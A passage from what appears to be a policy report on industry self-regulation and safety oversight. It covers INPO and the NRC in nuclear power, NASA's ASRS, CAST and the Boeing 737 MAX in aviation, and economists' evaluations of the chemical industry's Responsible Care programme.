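According to INPO's figures, the typical plant of the early 1980s had a capacity factor of 63%, which means it produced 63% of what it would have produced at full power all year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, so the same reactor would have produced about 44% more electricity. Automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, fell from six a year to none at most plants. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell by a factor of seven.

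More recent results are mostly good. In 2020, INPO set a ten-year goal of halving what it calls consequential events, which can be precursors of more serious ones. Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. But INPO found an adverse trend in scrams in 2024 and traced it to equipment such as turbine generators and main transformers. INPO's ratings cannot be used to measure progress over decades, because it has kept raising the standard for a good rating.

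Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In 1989, a ten-year review by the NRC described substantial changes in the regulator's practices as well as the industry's. Owners also had a financial incentive to improve. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Place himself gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

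The figures also measure reliability better than disaster risk. A scram costs the owner a day's sales or more, so preventing scrams pays for itself. Blandford and May found that after nuclear accidents, organizations had more often taken steps that also made plants more efficient, such as standard procedures, than steps that cost money immediately to avoid an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences. A high capacity factor may even mean that managers have put off an inspection.

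### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water, at some 150 times atmospheric pressure.

There had been signs for years. Rust and boric acid clogged air filters in the reactor building so quickly that workers had to keep replacing them and got used to doing so, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals. In 2001 the NRC learned of cracked nozzles at similar plants and asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but accepted an inspection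 in mid-February instead. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy.

INPO's evaluators had also been visiting Davis-Besse, and they did not prevent the damage. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had not given any plant a 5, its lowest rating, for more than a decade, so even Davis-Besse had not received one.

Two inspectors who each miss one problem in five will together miss only one in 25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but they could miss as many as one in five if the same things mislead both. Peers and regulators can both easily be misled when a plant has been running well. INPO later called Davis-Besse a "defining moment" for the industry. It told members to investigate any abnormal condition they could not readily explain, and in 2005 it built a set of safety-culture principles into its standards.

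### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted. In 2008 engineers at the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The plant's design allowed for less than 6 metres. Managers asked for further study and did not build new defences.

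An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "man-made" in July 2012 and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all power. Years earlier, regulators had told operators that they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. The main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This is an unusually clear case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

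TEPCO also had peers who could inspect it. It belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989, after Chernobyl, as a global counterpart to INPO. But Blandford and May say that WANO lacks real authority and mainly shares information, without financial incentives like those behind INPO's ratings. Peer review was also better suited to judging how people ran a plant than whether its designers had planned for a large enough tsunami. The regulator could have demanded better defences but was too close to the company to do so.

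Japan set up a new regulator outside the industry ministry in September 2012.

### What secrecy buys

INPO does not publish its evaluations, and its members agree not to pass them on or use them in lawsuits. The argument for confidentiality is that managers and operators will admit more to evaluators who can't embarrass them in public, and that evaluators will write more bluntly. A campaign group sued to get INPO reports held by the NRC, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public.

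The argument is plausible, given how reluctant people are to pass on bad news, but the evidence for it is thin. At Peach Bottom, confidentiality did not make the company candid, even with INPO. The executives ignored private criticism for three years, and the company's president left within weeks of the letter that Pate wanted the insurer and the regulator to see. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient. Even with confidentiality, staff have some reason to hide problems from the evaluators, because a rating can raise a utility's premiums.

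Blandford and May nevertheless regard INPO as a good balance between openness and privacy. The public can read the NRC's own assessment of every reactor, but these assessments do little to distinguish one plant from another. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). INPO's top category is more selective. In January 2026 it included just under 70% of the stations INPO monitors, some of them abroad, but INPO does not tell the public which ones. The arrangement is easiest to defend when the public can trust the NRC to act on what it finds.

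### The NRC since 2025

That trust has become harder to maintain. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, partly to speed up reactor approvals. One of them, quoted in an NRC staff paper, tells the agency to change its reactor inspections to "reduce unnecessary burdens". In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that by February 2026 the White House was reviewing all the agency's draft rules and had moved some of the agency's authority to the Energy Department. The agency was planning more than 75 rule changes for the year, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New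 Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). The headline of E&E News' *‘Not under attack’* suggests that the agency's new chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected claims of interference when members of Congress questioned him.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not protect a member of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. The case did not involve the NRC, but the energy lawyer Scott Segal of Bracewell (2026) said the NRC exercises the same kind of power. Jud Mathews, a law professor, argues in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that accidents are now more likely unless the industry, its insurers, Congress and the NRC itself make up for the agency's loss of independence. He thinks many companies have relied on the NRC for so long that they have forgotten how to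 analyse their own risks.

It is too early to test this forecast against accident records. The NRC can still fine operators and shut plants, and courts can still overturn licences that break the law. But a commissioner who votes to close a reactor now risks losing the job if the president objects. It is reasonable to worry about this added pressure, because the NRC was willing to spare FirstEnergy an expensive shutdown in 2001, when the law still protected its commissioners.

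Place told Gallier in January 2026 that INPO's dealings with the NRC had not changed, and that the executive orders had probably made INPO's work more important. INPO could inspect more often, but it can't order a shutdown. It has little contact with some of the companies designing very small reactors. It is drafting confidentiality agreements with other developers, who want to protect their designs. Some developers are seeking approval from the Energy Department through a pilot programme, and Place said INPO's role there was unclear. A company that stayed outside INPO could become a free rider, benefiting from the reputation of a common safety scheme without contributing to it. The established utilities have good reason to want such newcomers inspected, but INPO can only inspect companies that agree to it.

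## Aviation: confidential reporting and the Boeing 737 MAX

Like INPO, American aviation promises confidentiality to people who report safety problems, but it publishes many of their reports after removing the names. This arrangement brings in many reports from pilots, but it brought in very few about the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX before the first of two crashes. Most pilots had never heard of the software, and the people who understood it worked for Boeing.

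### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

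The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and can suspend pilots' licences, started a reporting programme in 1975. The FAA soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, and asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Anyone can file a report, including controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. Reporters write their names and addresses on a strip at the top of the form. Under the procedure in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends the strip back without keeping a copy, deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that nobody's confidentiality has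 been breached under NASA's management.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and its regulations forbid it to use them to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, such as from radar, it can still record it. But it will not fine or suspend a person who reported the incident to NASA within ten days, which the person can prove with the strip NASA returns. This waiver covers only inadvertent violations by people the FAA has not found in violation during the previous five years. It excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

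These terms make reporting worthwhile even for a pilot who cares only about keeping a licence. Reporting an honest mistake does not raise the chance of detection (q in the two-company example), because NASA does not tell the FAA who filed the report. Reporting also reduces the penalty (P) to zero.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent more than half of the 8,846 reports from February 2026, while mechanics sent only 260. The totals can't show whether flying is becoming more dangerous, because people choose whether to report and NASA does not verify what they write, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Staffing has also been a problem. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that only 20% of reports got full processing and that funding had been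 flat since 1997.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it alerts those who can act. It had sent more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. NASA also says that reports contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight.

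### Just culture

The waiver puts into practice what the psychologist James Reason in 1997 called a just culture, in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but recklessness still has consequences. Reason thought people would not report their errors without this assurance. His work has influenced the FAA's idea of safety culture, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024).

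An act can fall somewhere between an honest mistake, such as a pilot misreading an altimeter, and clear misconduct, such as flying drunk. A mechanic who skips a step that everyone on the shift skips has broken the rule on purpose, but perhaps without thinking it dangerous. The FAA's waiver would not apply, so a mechanic who wanted to report the habit would have to rely on anonymity alone. Yet regulators need to hear about such habits to catch the normalization of deviance early.

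The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an employer could still punish the mechanic. Many airlines therefore run their own reporting programmes, under agreements with unions and the FAA that limit what the employer can do.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

From July 1994 to January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and in 1997 the industry and the government set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to achieve it. Its members include the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions. They take part voluntarily and may not pass on each other's sensitive data without permission.

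Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, explained the method in an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). The team started with crashes in which the crew flies a working plane into the ground, as TWA 514's did. One group reconstructed ten such crashes step by step, proposed 106 remedies and scored how well each would work. Another group then assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and quick enough. A permanent measurement team weighted past accidents by severity, estimated how much each remedy would reduce the risk of each accident, and tracked whether members had done what they agreed to. By October 2007 CAST had chosen 65 projects and finished 40.

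Matthews reported that these projects had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73%, as estimated by CAST's own measurement team, and that they would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year. The FAA more often cites an 83% fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008, which its *Out Front on Airline Safety* attributes to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) calls industry consortia "key to improving safety outcomes" in aviation and nuclear power.

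Flying was already getting safer before CAST, however. Barnett (2019), in *How Safe Is It To Fly?*, calculated the chance that a passenger who picked a flight at random would die on it. In rich countries this risk had halved about every ten years since the 1960s. On American airlines it fell from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15, which is a nineteenfold improvement. The midpoints of those periods are 16 years apart, so the old trend alone would have produced an improvement of

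2^(16/10) ≈ 3

That leaves a factor of about six to explain. Part of it comes from the starting point, since 1994–96 was an unusually bad time for American airlines. The average risk in rich countries during the 1990s was 1 in 6 million. If American airlines had started at that level and followed the trend, their risk would have been about 1 in 18 million by 2011. Their actual risk was a third of that. But most of the deaths in the later period came from a single crash, near Buffalo in 2009, and a second crash like it would have reduced the threefold difference to less than twofold.

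So CAST and everything else that changed in American aviation together account for a gain of perhaps threefold. This could understate CAST's effect, because other countries copied its remedies, and China committed itself to 27 of them. But some of the remedies weren't voluntary. CAST's first project was a device that warns pilots of high ground ahead, and in 2000 the FAA made it compulsory, with a deadline of 2005. CAST probably helped most by working out which fixes were worth making, which the FAA could then force the remaining airlines to make.

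Boeing belonged to CAST from the start. But CAST learned about hazards mainly from accidents and incidents, so it was poorly placed to find hazards in a plane that had not yet entered service.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Before a new model can carry passengers, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. Each plane built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf, which is known as delegated certification. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA", but Boeing pays its members. Delegation uses engineers who know the design well and lets the FAA spend its own time on whatever is new or dangerous, but this works only if the FAA finds out what is new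 or dangerous.

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of the 737's main rival with more efficient engines. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing dropped the idea of an all-new plane and decided to put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. It told airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the new model, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if they did.

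The bigger engines sat higher and further forward, and in some manoeuvres the nose rose too easily. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Originally, MCAS worked only at high speed, when two kinds of sensor both indicated that it was needed, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the second kind of sensor from the system, so a single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

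Under the FAA's guidance, the worse the result of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one may happen no more than once in a billion and must not be possible from a single fault. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which allowed it to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic failure and made a single sensor acceptable. The rating assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

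According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a system similar to the 737 MAX's had performed well on its KC-46 military tanker, and argued that this was enough evidence. But the tanker's version used two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls.

In March 2016 Boeing also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's training specialists agreed, without knowing that MCAS now worked at low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the specialists. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

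On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out this step. The next day, the same plane crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people aboard. As with TWA 514, an earlier crew had survived the same problem, but the crew that crashed did not know what the earlier crew had learned.

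The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. Its analysts estimated that without a permanent fix the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That November an American captain reported to NASA that the MAX's manual was inadequate. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had done so.

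| | On paper | In the case of MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | The FAA | The FAA, but Boeing proposed the hazard rating that decided how strict it would be |
| **Who checks** | FAA engineers, and Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Mostly Boeing employees, while some FAA engineers had outdated information |
| **What a breach costs** | Fines, prosecution, loss of delegated powers | Little until the crashes, then a grounded fleet and a $2.5 billion settlement, most of it compensation to airlines |
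| **Who can stop the work** | The FAA | The FAA, which waited for a second crash |

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. It accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported. A committee set up by the transportation secretary reached a milder verdict in January 2020, concluding that delegation worked and should continue. Flying became much safer during decades of delegation, so delegation alone can't be enough to cause such a disaster. On the MAX, though, the FAA relied on Boeing to say which parts were dangerous enough for the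 FAA to examine, which does not protect against a company that fails to admit a danger.

### Independent accident investigators

Since 1975, the NTSB has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so it can criticize the FAA as freely as it criticizes airlines. It can't write rules, impose fines or ground planes, but it publishes its findings and recommendations. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and American law bars people from using the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

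The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country where it was designed takes part. Indonesia's investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of causes, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to MCAS without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The investigators had the flight recorders, so they did not have to rely on Boeing's account of what happened in the cockpit.

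Investigators can still disagree about the cause of a crash. In their final report in 2022, Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor failure in the second crash to an electrical fault. The NTSB and its French counterpart thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and said the report included too little about the crew. Ethiopia and the United States both had an interest in the findings, because Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is American.

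### What the FAA took back and what it returned

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of poor production quality. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it forbids managers from interfering with those employees. Before the FAA delegates decisions about a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

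The next serious failure was in the factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had opened the panel to repair rivets and closed it without putting back four bolts. They made no record of opening it, so no inspector knew to check it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and also faulted the FAA's oversight.

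The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. The limit made little difference at first because investigations and a strike kept output well below it in 2024, and Boeing reached it only in the second quarter of 2025 (FOX 13 Seattle, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*). The FAA raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). A production limit can cost Boeing far more than an ordinary fine. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines, much less than the price of one MAX. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a plane that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

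Two weeks later, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. After eight months, the FAA had found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all MAX and 787 planes. The comparison is useful evidence, but Boeing knew it was being evaluated, and the results do not show how careful it will be once the FAA pays less attention. The comparison also did not test design, and a perfectly built plane can still have a dangerous design.

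The FAA kept more of the design work on the two remaining MAX models. For the MAX 7, which it certified in August 2026, it "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, pilots' reactions and other critical matters, according to the FAA (2026). It also required changes to the flight-control software and the warnings pilots receive. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

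### Can inspectors assess a safety culture?

The FAA now says that its inspectors will also assess Boeing's safety culture. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, give reasons to doubt that inspectors can do this alone. In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to assess the culture of its own safety office, and the Academies examined its attempts in a 2024 report. Only 30% of staff answered a general workplace survey in 2022, and 37% answered a survey designed around safety the next year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually gets 70% or more. FAA officials concluded that their staff felt free to speak up. But staff who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to answer a survey, even an anonymous one, so the low response rates weaken that conclusion.

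The committee regarded surveys as a way to start conversations, and recommended following them with interviews, group discussions and visible action by senior managers. It thought annual surveys were too frequent because a large organization's culture changes slowly. FAA staff had already considered full assessments of the companies they oversee, but decided these would take too many people and too much expertise. Instead, they added prompts to inspectors' existing forms so that inspectors would record any worrying behaviour they noticed.

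The 2020 law led to a review of Boeing by a panel of outside experts, FAA staff and others. The panel interviewed more than 250 people at the company and reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees viewed Boeing's safety culture differently. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

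## Chemicals: statistical tests of the Responsible Care programme

Only some American chemical companies joined Responsible Care, whereas every American nuclear operator joined INPO. Federal law required both members and non-members of Responsible Care to report their toxic emissions and worst accidents, and economists have used these reports to test whether members did better.

### Bhopal and the industry's response

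On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The reaction heated the tank, and tens of tonnes of gas escaped over the city. Managers had switched off the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cool, and workers had disconnected the flare that could have burned some of the gas. Estimates of the number of deaths range from under 4,000 to 20,000. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, but sabotage would not explain why the safety equipment was out of use.

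Americans' opinion of the industry was already falling. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the share of people with a favourable view fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe or doesn't trust to control themselves.

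The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, promised to follow ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices between them. The codes covered pollution, fires and explosions, workers' health, transport, customers' use of products, and emergency planning with neighbouring communities.

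The codes specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association did not publish individual companies' results. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

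### Who joined and whether they improved

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has compiled from individual plants' reports since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms, with data through 1996. Members made up less than a tenth of the firms but owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so the researchers gave more weight to chemicals for which companies must report smaller spills to the government. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each narrow sector and year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and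 a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Large firms were more likely to be members, as were firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms whose names business students recognized. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members also tended to work in dirtier sectors, and to emit more than other firms of their size in the same sector.

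From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap of 0.045 points a year was statistically significant but small compared with the typical spread between firms of 0.8 points. King and Lenox also compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left. This removes the effect of any fixed differences between members and non-members, but it depends on the few firms that changed status. Firms' estimated improvement was still slower while they were members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore does not establish that membership harmed firms' performance, but it found no sign of a benefit.

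Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members improve more than members, by drawing campaigners' and regulators' attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

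### Adverse selection

King and Lenox attribute the dirty membership partly to adverse selection, in which firms with the most to hide tend to join a scheme that does not check its members' conduct. Suppose membership costs 2 and halves what a company expects to pay for lawsuits and inspections. A clean company that expects to pay 2 would save only 1, so it stays out. A dirty company that expects to pay 10 would save 5, so it joins. If an auditor made companies clean up before joining, and this cost the dirty company 6, joining would cost it 8 in total to save 5, so it would stay out too. Membership would then show that a company is clean, which might make it valuable enough for clean companies to join.

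The evidence that polluting firms joined Responsible Care to hide behind it is weaker than it looks. Most of the members in 1990 had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, so they can't have joined for that reason. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 also polluted more than others of their size and sector, which fits the theory better, but so did the firms that left.

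The same lack of checks also lets a company become a free rider after joining, even if it joined for innocent reasons.

### A second look at pollution

Firms chose whether to join, which makes any comparison of members with non-members hard to interpret. If a company joined because it expected trouble cutting its pollution, its poor record afterwards may have nothing to do with the programme. Some of King and Lenox's data were also unreliable, because they estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from a production figure that companies reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

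Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for self-selection with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect the plant under study. They give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care's pollution code costs Dow less to follow, so Dow is more likely to be a member. Its Louisiana plant is then more likely to belong to a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The economists could then test whether plants in the programme for such outside reasons polluted less. They also used firms' membership of the association before 1989 and the share of plants in each sector that took part as instruments.

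Their sample covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, and its pollution intensity by 15.1%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so a 15.9% increase would cancel out three to four years of that decline.

The method fails if Dow's engineers apply in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey, because the instrument then affects pollution directly. The estimated effect also depends on the sample and the model. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on pollution intensity, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Whether Responsible Care raised pollution is therefore uncertain,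 but the range suggests that at best it reduced pollution only slightly.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. The estimated reduction was 85.9% for accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes.

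Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, explain their method. They counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had more of these, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members. But members' plants were larger and dirtier, so the economists again looked for a reason to join that would not itself affect accidents. The law already required companies to control certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that emitted mainly these had to clean up anyway, so it could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The equipment that removes such pollutants treats gas on its way out of the plant, and the economists argue that it does little to prevent an explosion inside.

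A cut of 69.3% implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The 85.9% cut implies 6.7 accidents of the narrower kind per 100 plants a year. But the narrower kind is part of the total and can't exceed it, so at least one of these estimates must be far from the true figure. Both are significant only at the 10% level, so if the programme had no effect, chance would still produce a result this strong up to one time in ten.

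The economists also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, and estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Adding this to members' actual accident rate gives the rate expected without the programme, which implies a reduction of about 29%. Matching can't correct for differences that the data do not record, but 29% is much easier to believe. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it failed to cut pollution.

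A programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and liability, and that much of the work is getting senior managers' attention. Responsible Care did this by making chief executives sign the yearly reports and face their peers at regional meetings, and by making plants audit their own safety. Workers had good reason to cooperate because they were the most likely to be hurt. Cutting emissions often meant buying new equipment, and a company gained little from it when the law did not restrict the chemical. In the two-company example, a company always does better by breaking the pledge. But keeping a pledge to prevent accidents may save a company more than it spends, whatever its rival does, and such a pledge needs reminders more than penalties.

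Members may also have gained a better reputation than their emissions justified. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. Outsiders may have correctly seen the industry as safer, or the programme may have reassured them without good reason. The political scientist Michael Givel concluded the latter from the association's once-confidential documents, calling the programme a publicity effort to hold off regulation.

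### Outside certification

By the late 1990s some industry leaders were publicly admitting that Responsible Care had disappointed them. When Lenox's findings drew attention again in 2002, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council told the Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed an outside body to certify its management system. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to reform the programme.

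Researchers have not found that third-party certification remedied the programme's failings. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were.

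These results don't prove that certification had no effect. Serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement, and some members may have prepared for the auditors before 2005, which would make the comparison less clear. But there is also reason to expect little effect, because the auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its emissions and hazards, and a company could have an excellent system while setting its targets too low.

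King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders" as well as audits. INPO had such penalties because the NRC backed it. Responsible Care's certifiers were outsiders and may have been well informed, but the penalty still depended on a trade association that had been unwilling to expel anyone.

### Process-safety rules made by law

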